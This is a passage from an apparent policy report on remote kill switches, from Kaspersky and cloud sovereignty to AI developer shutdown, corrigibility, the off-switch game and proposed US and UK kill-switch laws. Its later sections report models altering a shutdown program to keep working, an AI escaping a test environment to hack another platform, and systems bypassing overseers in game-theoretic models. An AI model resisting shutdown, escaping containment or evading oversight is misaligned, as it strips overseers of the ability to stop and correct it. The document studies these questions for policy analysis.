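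The US Commerce Department still banned the software in June 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) relies mainly on Russia's power over the company. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Antivirus software can reach everything on a computer, so the department feared that Russia could use it to steal files or install malicious code. It also feared that Kaspersky might withhold updates from chosen customers and leave them exposed to new viruses. Inspectors at a transparency centre can examine the updates a company sends, but they cannot tell whether it will withhold the next one.

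Kaspersky (2024) replied that it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, and that the department had acted on "theoretical concerns". The published decision describes what Russia could do but gives no example of Kaspersky doing it. The department's detailed answer to the company's proposals is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stricter arrangement might have worked.

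The ban also stopped Kaspersky from updating its existing American customers' software after 29 September 2024. The US government thus cut off the updates it had feared losing, although customers had about three months to find another product.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

In April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. According to its May 2026 progress report, *One year on*, Microsoft's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission now include this commitment.

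The clause gives those customers a legal right, and a lawsuit would make a suspension slower and more public. But Microsoft promised only to contest an order, and did not say whether it would keep the service running while the case was pending. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 leaves little time to go to court, and unless a judge suspended it in time, Microsoft's managers would have to obey it or risk penalties. If the company lost the case, the court could require it to close accounts, stop updates and withdraw its engineers.

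The promise is also narrow. A private hospital has no such clause unless it negotiates one. An order to cut off a single person, such as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, might not count as an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe.

Microsoft also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. Brad Smith, its president, said these arrangements would begin "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune. An American court would find it hard to seize the Swiss copies, but it might order Microsoft to cancel the partners' rights or to stop helping them. A European court might refuse to recognise the cancellation. The partners would still need data centres and would have to run a vast system without the engineers who wrote it.

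Microsoft has acknowledged a similar limit on its promises about data. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, the top lawyer at Microsoft France, whether the company would ever give French public-sector data to the US government without France's consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he could not rule it out under oath, though he said it had never happened.

### Giving someone else control

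Under software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer after a stated event, usually the supplier's bankruptcy or the end of support. This works best for a program the customer runs on its own computers, because the customer can hire programmers to maintain it. A customer of a hosted service would receive the code but no servers to run it on. The deposit must also be complete and up to date, and the difficulties in Banbury show how hard it can be to rebuild a product from source.

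Some suppliers go further and have a locally owned operator run the service from the start. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Capgemini and Orange, offers Microsoft's cloud software under French control. Delos, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, is building a similar service for Germany's public sector.

Amazon kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg in January 2026, but separated it from the rest of its business. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as "physically and logically separate" from its other cloud regions. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon launches EU-supervised cloud service* (2026) reports that a separate EU company led by EU citizens runs it, and that it can keep working if global communications fail. *AWS flips switch on Euro cloud as sovereignty fears mount*,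 from the news digest Briefly, reports that its staff have their own copy of the source code needed to maintain it. Amazon says an advisory board has a legal duty to act in the European cloud's interest.

The most independent buyers run the software in their own buildings, with no connection to the supplier. Microsoft now offers a version of its Azure cloud that can run this way, and the Pentagon's copies of Claude already did. Israel has some of the same independence because it has the right to maintain its own F-35s. Britain settled for a political promise and a share of an American laboratory.

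### One suspension order under each arrangement

Suppose Washington orders an American cloud company to cut off a European finance ministry by midnight.

1. The order reaches the company's headquarters. The company can ask a judge to suspend it, but must obey if the judge declines.
2. Headquarters tells whoever runs the ministry's servers to switch the service off.
3. The people running the servers obey or refuse.
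4. The company stops sending updates and technical help.

| Arrangement | Who could refuse to switch it off | What the ministry has the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud contract | Nobody outside the company | No service |
| Contract with Microsoft's promise | Nobody outside the company, if the judge declines | No service until partners can run the Swiss copy |
| Software escrow for a hosted service | Nobody outside the company | Perhaps the code, but no service |
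| Amazon's European cloud | The European managers, against their owner's instructions | A working service, if they refuse |
| Locally owned operator | The operator | A working service without new updates |
| Disconnected system | The ministry's own staff | A working service without new updates |

Amazon's arrangement is the hardest to judge. Its European managers could argue that local law forbids them to obey a US order, and the technical separation might prevent headquarters from acting without them. But an owner can usually replace a subsidiary's managers, and the US government could punish the American parent if the subsidiary refused. No known order has tested the arrangement.

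A local operator has no American parent, but it may still give way for fear of sanctions, as ProcoliX did. Local operators and disconnected customers also depend on the supplier for security fixes, so their systems become less secure each month if the supplier stops providing them. Even so, the finance ministry would have had time to move to another system, which is much better than losing its service at midnight.

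### A switch that needs several keys

A supplier can keep a kill switch but make it impossible to use alone. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the product obeys a shutdown command only if three of five key holders have signed it. Three must therefore agree to disable the product, and any three can block a shutdown by refusing to sign, because only two signatures are left. If a scheme with n holders requires k signatures, the number needed to block is

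n − k + 1.

Suppose a shutdown needs approval from three of five parties: the supplier, the supplier's government, the buyer, the buyer's government and a testing laboratory in a neutral country. An American supplier and the US government could not disable a European buyer's machines on their own, and the buyer and its government could not block a safety recall on their own. If the two sides disagreed, the laboratory would decide.

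Sharing the keys also protects against theft. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year, the chance that thieves get at least three of the five keys is about 1 in 100,000. But sharing makes the switch less reliable in an emergency. If each holder has a 10 percent chance of missing an urgent call, a shutdown that requires three of the five signatures fails about 1 time in 100, while one that requires all five fails 41 times in 100.

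These figures assume that the holders are independent. If three of them were American companies, one government might be able to order all three to sign. The scheme also doesn't prevent withdrawal of support, which needs no signature. A supplier that can update the software on its own could remove the signature rule, so updates would need three signatures too. That would delay urgent security fixes.

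### Rules on using the switch

Contracts can also limit how a supplier uses a switch it controls alone. A log that the supplier cannot alter, shared with the buyer, would record who sent each command and when. Such a log would have helped Ukraine when SpaceX and the White House disagreed about its Starshield limits. A log discourages secret use, but the buyer reads it only after the service has stopped.

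A notice period helps more, provided the buyer can find a replacement before it ends. But a supplier shouldn't have to wait 30 days to stop a battery that might catch fire. The contract therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and the supplier will usually be the first to decide what counts as one.

Limiting the grounds for a shutdown, for example to missed payments and proven safety faults, makes it harder for a supplier to threaten one to raise its price. However, few suppliers could rule out shutdowns required by legal orders, which many foreign buyers fear most.

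Compensation has the same weakness. If a supplier could extract €5 million by threatening a suspension but would owe €8 million for carrying it out, the threat is not very credible. But a government that orders a suspension does not pay the €8 million, and suppliers often exclude liability for obeying the law. Microsoft promises to compensate customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU law, but its 2025 announcement offers them no compensation if their service is suspended.

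### AI models and chips

AI suppliers have made more progress in handing control to buyers than in sharing it with them. The Pentagon's version of Claude, for example, is a leading model that its developer cannot shut off after handing it over.

Shared control of chips is less advanced. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed attaching a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips to enforce rules on their use. Governments could agree on the rules and inspect the design, but the hardware did not yet exist. Nvidia has working location software, but only Nvidia runs it.

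Bill Foster's planned bill on chip licences would raise the question of who signs the renewals. If three of five holders had to agree to keep a chip running, any three could stop it by doing nothing. With a shared shutdown command, holders have to agree to stop the chip, so a buyer who welcomed one scheme might reasonably refuse the other.

No leading AI developer is known to have given foreign customers a vote on whether to shut a model down.

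### What a supplier without a switch cannot do

A supplier that gives up all control to reassure buyers also gives up its power to recall a dangerous product. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic could apply a new safeguard to every Fable user because it ran the model itself. If 1,000 companies had been running their own disconnected copies, Anthropic could only have sent them the safeguard and asked them to install it. If 90 percent had installed it within a month, 100 companies would still have been running the model without it.

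A buyer may accept that risk when a fault would harm only the buyer. A ministry that postpones a security fix mostly endangers its own files, and it can weigh that danger against its fear of a foreign order. It is harder to leave the choice to the buyer when a fault could harm other people, for example if a model helped its users break into hospitals' computers. The company running the model might not know about the harm, or might profit from it.

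Sharing a kill switch among several parties preserves some power to recall the product but delays its use. A supplier that needs two other signatures has to persuade two organisations that the danger is real, perhaps at night and with incomplete evidence. Buyers who fear a false alarm will want a stricter approval process than people who fear the product will.

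## What separates the accepted cases from the refused ones

Few suppliers in these disputes gave up or shared control of a switch, but many customers bought anyway. The table compares the main cases. The Crypto AG row concerns secret access to messages, not a shutdown.

| Case | Who holds the switch | Trigger | Was the buyer told? | Who benefits | Cost of a wrong shutdown | Alternatives | What buyers did |
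|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Washington, through parts, data and updates | A political dispute | Yes, about the dependence | The United States | Weaker defence in a war | European fighters, after years | Several bought more; Spain refused; Canada is undecided |
| Huawei 5G | Huawei, perhaps under Beijing's orders | A government order | Yes, about updates | Operators, from updates; Beijing, from a shutdown | Lost mobile service | Ericsson and Nokia | Australia and Britain refused; Spain stayed |
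| Chinese solar inverters | The maker | A command, or use in the wrong market | Unclear | The maker | Lost power; an unstable grid if many stop | Few, since Chinese makers dominate | Lithuania blocked remote control but let owners keep them |
| Nvidia H20 in China | Nobody, according to Nvidia; Washington can stop updates | A US order | Nvidia denied having a switch | Washington | Halted AI work | Chinese chips of similar quality | Beijing discouraged purchases |
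| Crypto AG | The CIA and BND | None needed | No | The secret owners | Exposed secrets | Rival or home-made machines | Many stayed for decades |
| Deere tractors | Deere and its dealers | A fault or replacement part | Partly | Deere and its dealers | A lost crop | Older tractors | Bought, then campaigned and sued |
| Newag trains | Disputed | Long stops, certain dates, rival workshops | No | Disputed | Cancelled services | Other train makers | Kept ordering |
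| Starter interrupters | The lender | A missed payment | Yes | The lender, and borrowers who get a loan | A stranded driver | Few, with poor credit | Accepted them with the loan |
| Phone activation locks | The owner, through the maker's server | Someone erases the phone | Yes | The owner | A useless phone | Turning the lock off | Accepted |
| Ugandan solar loans | The lender | A missed payment | Yes | Lender and borrower | Nights without light | Few other loans | About six in seven who wanted the loan accepted the lock |
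| Claude at the Pentagon | Nobody, after delivery | A use Anthropic had banned | Yes | Anthropic, which wanted limits | A failed operation | OpenAI and others | Excluded Claude |
| Claude Fable 5 abroad | Anthropic, under US orders | An export order | Not in advance | Washington | Up to 18 days of lost work | Older Claude models, open-weight models | Sought guarantees and fallbacks |

Disclosure does not separate the accepted cases from the refused ones. Crypto AG's customers kept using machines with a weakness nobody had told them about, while BMW's customers rejected a heated-seat subscription that the company had explained in advance.

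The buyer's control over the trigger is a better guide to which cases are accepted. An iPhone's owner can turn the lock off, and a Ugandan household can end a lockout with one payment, but a mobile operator could do nothing to stop Beijing from giving Huawei an order. Starter interrupters are a partial exception. USASF disabled thousands of cars whose owners were not in default, yet people with poor credit kept accepting such devices because they had few other ways to finance a car.

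### A simple rule

A rule of thumb combines most of the table's columns. A buyer accepts a switch if

B > p × L,

where B is the benefit of accepting it, p is the chance that someone uses it against the buyer's wishes, and L is the loss this would cause. B may come from the switch itself, as with a lock that deters thieves. It may also be a cheaper loan or a better aircraft that the buyer can get only by accepting the switch. The rule is only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented.

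Suppose B is €30,000 and L is €500,000. The buyer accepts if p is 2 percent, because the expected loss is only €10,000, but refuses if p is 10 percent, because the expected loss rises to €50,000. The threshold is 6 percent, where the expected loss equals B.

A political quarrel can raise p without any change in the product. The F-35 did not change between January and March 2025, but Fortune (2025) linked the new fear of a kill switch to the Trump administration's stance on the war in Ukraine. A government that put p at 2 percent in January might have put it at 10 percent in March and refused an aircraft it had been ready to buy.

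German companies describe a similar change in their view of American cloud services. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, surveyed 603 firms for *Deutsche Cloud* (2026). Among those using cloud services, 64 percent said US government policy was forcing them to rethink their cloud strategy, up from 50 percent a year earlier.

A spare supplier lowers L. If switching to one quickly cut the buyer's loss from 500 to 200, a 10 percent chance of a shutdown would mean an expected loss of 20. The buyer would then accept if keeping the spare ready cost less than 10. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services ran effectively on local computers at modest cost. A public authority with such a system in reserve would lose less if a foreign supplier cut it off.

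But the same rival can also lower B, because a buyer that can get an equally good product without a switch gains nothing by accepting one. Alternatives therefore make buyers more willing to accept a switch only if the alternatives are good enough for an emergency but noticeably worse for everyday use. Chinese open-weight models may meet both conditions for some of Anthropic's customers.

### Buyers who seem to break the rule

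Denmark and Belgium worried about American control and still ordered more F-35s. This fits the rule, because a buyer that already owns a product avoids switching costs by staying with it. If switching would cost 40, B rises from 30 to 70, so the buyer accepts even an expected loss of 50. The buyer still has good reason to complain about that loss, and complaining may win better terms. Bitkom likewise found that 71 percent of German firms buy cloud services from the United States, although only 8 percent would prefer to.

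Australia refused Huawei without publishing proof of a kill switch. Under the rule it did not need proof, because a small chance of an enormous loss is enough. If L were 5,000, a p of 1 percent would give an expected loss of 50. The answer also depends on who is counting the losses. In *Who Needs Trust for 5G?*, Mitchell (2020) asks both how far people need to trust the equipment and which people need to. A mobile operator that loses its network loses revenue and customers, while a government also has to consider the hospitals and power companies that depend on the network. The two can agree about p and still disagree about the purchase, as German operators and their regulator may be doing now.

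This flexibility is also the rule's main weakness. A government that keeps its estimates secret can justify any refusal by assuming a large enough loss. A fairer test is whether buyers change their decisions when only one term in the rule changes. China's shift from discouraging Nvidia's H20 to allowing some purchases of the much better H200 fits the rule, because the benefit was the main thing that changed.

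European policy on solar inverters also fits this pattern. In April 2026 the European Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from countries it classified as high-risk. According to S&P Global, the rule was due to take effect in November 2026 for grid-connected projects and in April 2027 for off-grid ones. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) notes that existing systems may stay in place. An installed inverter might be just as easy to disable as a new one, but replacing it costs more than choosing a different one at the start.

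The rule is harder to fit to Crypto AG's customers, because the chance that someone would use the secret access against them was close to 100 percent. They accepted the product because they believed the chance was low, so p must mean the buyer's estimate, not the true chance. Experience did little to correct that estimate, because spying, unlike a shutdown, can go unnoticed. The rule can therefore explain why a buyer accepted a product without showing that the decision was wise.

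### Why the cases cannot show how much demand was lost

To calculate lost demand, researchers would need to know how many people would have bought the same product without the switch. Almost none of these cases offers that comparison, and the most visible ones are probably unusual. Journalists covered Canada's review of the F-35 and Portugal's doubts about it, but Lockheed Martin had 408 F-35s on order in January 2025, according to *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, an article on its website. That total includes American orders, but it gives some idea of how many purchases continued without a public dispute.

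Quiet acceptance is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) warns manufacturers not to assume that people who buy and use a device understand or accept its data practices, and adds that some people may become less willing to use a device that gives them no control over those practices. Sales figures still include buyers who stop using a smart speaker or disconnect it from the internet.

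Buyers who fear a shutdown often have other reasons to refuse a product. Spain would have gained factory work from a European fighter even if it had trusted Washington completely. Some governments also wanted to retaliate against American tariffs, and Fortune (2025) described the F-35 as a target for them. An analysis by the EU Institute for Security Studies cites the cyber threat from Chinese inverters as a reason for a "Made in Europe" requirement in critical infrastructure. The requirement may be sensible security policy, but it would also protect European manufacturers, so a fall in Chinese sales would not show how much of the drop was due to fear.

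Another difficulty is that buyers may take years to act on a decision, so low losses in the first year after a shutdown could mean that customers do not mind, or that they are still planning to leave. British operators have until the end of 2027 to remove equipment that their government decided against in 2020. Only 34 percent of German firms that use cloud services have ever changed provider, and 59 percent cited obstacles such as difficult data transfers.

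Bitkom published its survey of German firms on 17 June 2026, five days after the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two Claude models. But it had finished the interviews in May, so the answers cannot show how the firms reacted to that order.

### What buyers would pay to avoid a switch

The closest measure of lost demand comes from the Ugandan loan trial, where the lock cut take-up by 7 percentage points. Gertler and colleagues compare this with a lending study in Tanzania, where asking borrowers for 20 percent collateral also cut take-up by 7 points. Borrowers may therefore object to risking their property in any form, rather than to remote disabling in particular.

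Phone loans give some idea of what borrowers gain by accepting a lock. PayJoy, which sells lockable phones, offered leases that added up to 50 percent to a phone's price, while other leases added 100 percent or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can't afford the latest smartphone?* (2016). On a $200 phone, the customer would save at least $100 by accepting the lock.

*The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* (Gertler, Green and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from a pricing experiment with about 30,000 phone buyers in Mexico, that access to such credit was worth as much as a 3.4 percent rise in income over two years. This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the buyers could not borrow elsewhere. The figure is the value of the loan that the lock makes possible, so it helps to estimate B but does not show what people would pay to remove the lock.

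In the economists' model, waiting to lock the phone until a borrower had missed ten weekly payments raised the benefit for the safest borrowers by 10 to 15 percent. Disabling only some of the phone's functions lowered it, because the weaker incentive to repay outweighed the gentler treatment. A supplier might therefore reduce resistance more by delaying a lock than by weakening it, at least with reliable customers.

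In surveys, more companies worry about dependence than would pay to end it. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 85 percent of firms said Germany depended too much on American cloud providers. Only 12 percent would pay 10 to 20 percent more for a German service that protected their data from foreign access, up from 7 percent in 2025. The share that would not accept any disadvantage fell from 65 to 58 percent. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, concluded after the earlier survey that a German cloud "must be just as good and just as cheap" as its rivals, according to heise online's *Cloud*.

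The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. heise online's *Data protection trumps price* reports another survey, in which 65 percent of cloud users said European servers and compliance with EU privacy law mattered more to them than a low price. People can easily agree with that when they aren't told the extra cost. Both surveys also asked mainly about protecting data, and a firm might pay for privacy without expecting a shutdown.

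Farmers' answers need similar caution. In a National Farmers Union survey of 75 American farmers, 77 percent said they had chosen older equipment because of restrictions on correcting software errors, according to Voice of Muscatine's *National Farmers Union study underscores farmers’ desire for right to repair reform* (2022). The sample is small, the union supports repair reform, and older tractors are usually cheaper as well as easier to repair. *Farmers' Preference to Precision Agriculture Data Management* uses a choice experiment, in which people choose between offers with different features so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Discounts, ownership of the data and privacy guarantees all affected farmers' willingness to sign a data contract. The experiment did not cover locks on the machines.

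Actual sales can also be a misleading measure of what buyers value. The four largest record companies removed the copy locks from their digital music at different times between 2007 and 2009, so Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, could compare albums with and without them. Removing the locks raised digital sales by 10 percent, but the gain went to less popular albums, and sales of the same artists' less popular albums at other record companies also rose. Zhang concluded that easier sharing had helped listeners discover the music, and found no evidence that they valued an unlocked album more.

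A choice experiment could measure resistance to AI shutdown more directly. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked each participant six times to choose one of two hypothetical AI plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. They did not differ in who could suspend the service. Researchers could vary that and the length of notice, then calculate how large a discount would make people accept a plan that a foreign government could stop.

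Such an experiment would probably still overstate what people would pay. In *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022), researchers offered people real money to let their devices run more slowly. Users wanted $2.27 a day to accept a 10 percent slowdown, but $11.32 when asked the same question in a survey with no money at stake. If companies exaggerate in the same way, fewer than 12 percent of German firms would actually pay more for a protected cloud.

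## How shutting down a deployed AI differs from disabling a product

Suppose researchers found that buyers wanted a large discount before they would accept an AI model that its developer could switch off. Someone who had studied remote shutdown in fighter jets and tractors might then argue as follows.

1. Buyers avoid products that their supplier can disable.
2. Developer shutdown gives an AI company this power.
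3. The market will therefore favour AI that developers cannot shut down.

If the argument is sound, it is bad news for anyone who expects developers to withdraw a dangerous model. But each step needs qualifying.

The product cases support only a narrow claim about buyers, that they count the risk of a hostile shutdown against a product and refuse it when they can easily avoid that risk. Denmark ordered more F-35s, and most Ugandan borrowers accepted a lock on their lights. Many people do see such a risk in American online services. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* reports that 74 percent of respondents to a survey by Proton, a Swiss company, worried about losing access to services, and that some ranked this above ransomware. Proton benefits from this worry because it sells an alternative to American email and storage. Worried customers also often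 stay with their current provider.

When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can shut it down much as other suppliers can with their kill switches, as customers of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026. The developer has no such switch for a copy that the customer runs, such as the Pentagon's version of Claude.

For the conclusion to hold, somebody must also offer a model without the switch that is nearly as good, and governments must allow it. The conclusion concerns AI that developers cannot shut down, which is different from AI that nobody can shut down. A bank that replaces a hosted model with a copy on its own computers escapes the developer's control, but its engineers can still stop the copy. None of the product cases suggests that buyers want a machine they cannot stop themselves.

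### Stop buttons, developer shutdown and corrigibility

An operator's stop button lets whoever is using an AI system halt it. The bank's engineers could end the program that runs the model, or withdraw the model's permission to move money. The EU's AI Act will require a "stop" button or a similar procedure for AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment, so that the person overseeing the system can stop it safely.

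With developer shutdown, the company that made the model can stop it whether or not the bank agrees, and so can a government that can give that company orders.

Corrigibility is a property of the model itself. If an engineer at a bank presses stop while an AI agent is halfway through a batch of payments, a corrigible agent does not try to finish the batch by another route. The agent's corrigibility gives a developer in another country no power over the bank unless the developer has a connection to the model and the model treats the developer as authorised.

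The bank can therefore want a stop button and a corrigible model while refusing to let the developer shut the model down. The Pentagon took roughly this position in its dispute with Anthropic. It would not accept a supplier's veto, and it also feared that a model's built-in refusals might keep the model from following orders. So resistance to kill switches is not evidence that buyers want incorrigible AI. It might even make them want corrigibility more, because a company that runs a disconnected copy cannot ask the developer to step in if its own stop button fails.

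### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when a machine should let a person switch it off. In the model, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the action would help its human. It can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

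Call the action's value to the human U. Acting at once yields the average value of U, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, the good actions go ahead and the bad ones count as 0, so the average result is

E[max(U, 0)].

This is never worse than acting at once or switching off.

Suppose an AI system's action is worth +10 to the company using it with probability 0.95, and −20 with probability 0.05. Acting freely yields an average of

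0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.

A perfect overseer stops the bad actions and raises the average to 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A system certain that its action was good would expect no gain from waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue for designing systems to be uncertain about what people want.

Real overseers make mistakes. If an overseer stops every bad action but also half the good ones, the average falls to 4.75. The company would do better with no overseer, so it refuses. It would tolerate an overseer who wrongly stopped up to about one good action in ten. To the company, a foreign government that might suspend a model for its own reasons is much like the overseer who stops half the good actions.

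Now suppose that each bad action also costs outsiders 1,000, perhaps because the system damages a hospital's computers.

| | Average value to the company | Average value including outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts freely | 8.5 | −41.5 |
| A perfect overseer | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| An overseer who also stops half the good actions | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Nobody uses the system | 0 | 0 |

Even the poor overseer is worth having once harm to outsiders is counted. But the company's own payoff doesn't change, so it still refuses the overseer. Making the company liable for only part of the loss could change its decision. If it had to pay 75 for each bad action, letting the AI act freely would yield 4.75, no more than the company gets with the poor overseer. A company that had little money, or expected nobody to trace the harm, would still prefer to have no overseer.

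The overseer also has to catch nearly all the bad actions. If the poor overseer missed one in ten of them, the total would fall to about −0.35, and it would be better not to use the system.

These figures also matter for the AI's design. A system that aimed only to benefit the company, and that estimated the same odds, would bypass the poor overseer for the same reason the company refuses one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any pattern of beliefs and human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, because it knows things the human does not.

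A strictly corrigible system goes further and accepts a shutdown even when it calculates that the person is making a mistake, because the calculation may be wrong. If the true chance of a bad action were 40 percent instead of 5, the company would lose an average of 2 by letting the system act freely, but would gain 3 with the poor overseer in place.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

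When a lender locks a solar battery, the household suffers most of the harm, and its neighbours are no safer. An AI model that helps intruders break into hospitals harms people who never bought it, and those people may benefit from a shutdown that the model's users oppose. The closest product case is the American plan to require cars to detect drunk drivers, which would protect other people on the road as well as the driver. Many buyers dislike the idea, but Congress has so far kept the mandate. Harm to outsiders weakens the analogy between AI and other products, because buyers' preferences alone may not decide what companies can sell.

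Unlike a harvester, an AI agent might also try to defeat its own lock. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models altered the shutdown program so that they could keep working. Explicitly telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this behaviour in several models but did not always end it. Results varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions, so the tests do not show that the models wanted to survive. They may have learned in training to finish tasks.

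In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. Escaping from a test is different from resisting a shutdown, but a system that can break into other computers might be able to run on one that neither its operator nor its developer can shut down.

This possibility also weakens the analogy, because it gives buyers a reason to want someone else to be able to shut the model down. A bank whose own stop button had failed might be glad that the developer could cut the model off, but it would still want to know who else could order the developer to do so.

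The developer of a hosted model controls it from the start, whereas a carmaker has to install something in a car before it can disable the car remotely. Oslo's transport authority could cut a bus's remote connection and keep the bus running, but a customer that cuts its connection to a hosted model can no longer use the model. This strengthens the claim that developer shutdown is a kill switch. It also makes the market forecast less likely in the short run, since a buyer that wants the best models usually has to accept hosting.

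A single order can also cut off every customer at once. Washington could stop sending spare parts to one F-35 operator while the others kept flying, but the June 2026 order cut off every customer from both models. A hospital whose software fails can normally send patients to another hospital nearby, but not if both rely on the same model. This strengthens the analogy, because it makes a wrongful shutdown more harmful and substitutes harder to find.

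A government that orders a shutdown for good reasons faces the same problem. A-Team Insight, a trade site, warns that authorities who do not know which services depend on which systems may have to choose between letting a dangerous system keep doing damage and shutting down the equipment it runs on, which could also cut off unrelated services. The site recommends layered containment, for which companies would first have to list their AI systems and what depends on them.

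Open-weight models strengthen the argument most, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. The thieves who took the Melitopol harvesters still had to find someone to defeat the lock, whereas someone with a copied model needs only enough computing power to run it. Buyers who fear a shutdown can therefore choose an open-weight model, an alternative that Canada's air force lacks. But nobody can stop every copy, because each owner controls only its own, and an owner using one to attack people will not want to stop it.

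### California's vetoed bill and its successor

If buyers will not pay to protect outsiders, lawmakers can require developers to be able to shut their models down. Customers then need to know who could shut a model down, on what grounds, and what protection they would have.

California's legislature passed the best-known early proposal, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down promptly and completely. The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not downloaded ones. The bill largely left the developer to decide when a shutdown was necessary, although the state's attorney general could sue over violations. Customers' one modest protection was that the developer had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

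Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Two years later, in September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that gave a working group two months to suggest how to strengthen California's AI safety laws, including whether to require developers to be able to switch their models off. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 15 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The company agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but said that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, much as Newsom had said of SB 1047.

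Anthropic preferred narrower measures, such as turning off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. If one customer in 1,000 is using a model to attack hospitals, cutting off that customer leaves the other 999 with a working service. But this works only if the developer can identify the right customer, and it doesn't address a fault in the model itself.

For a more general danger, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could pause the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. The developer would still carry out the shutdown, but a judge would decide whether it was justified. Customers might also learn from a hearing that a shutdown was possible, a warning nobody gave them in June. After the June order, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this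 safeguard. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's recommendations supported shutdown controls but not court orders to block risky models.

### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, days after news of the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

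The developer would therefore operate the switch, and the executive branch could tell it to do so, as in June. The stated ground for a shutdown is that a system can cause catastrophic harm. How much this restrains the government depends on how the law defines "catastrophic" and how much evidence the secretary needs. Many general-purpose models can help with both programming and hacking, so a loose test of capability could cover most leading models.

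Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Stan. Those duties would help investigators find out what went wrong, but they would not give customers notice, a substitute model or money.

The June order relied on export rules written for other purposes. The bill might still improve on that, because a law made for emergencies would at least specify who could act and require that person to consult others. But foreign customers would gain little if the government could still use export controls whenever it could not meet the new law's test.

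Lieu argued that the switch was necessary because AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen quote this in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) and call the idea good science fiction but bad policy. They describe a fictional attack in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown command sent through the servers' ordinary controls would then fail, but someone at the data centre could still cut the power, so the scenario is a better argument against switches that rely on those controls than against all kill switches.

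In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that the most basic questions about an AI kill switch remain "dangerously unclear": who would use it, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. They also cite a poll that helps explain why lawmakers are interested anyway, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

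### Britain's refusal

The British proposal gave the switch to a minister and applied it mainly to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons in June 2026 that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill to create one, with the support of 11 other MPs from several parties. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the text.

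Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let a secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The risk could be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national defence, or severe harm to human life.

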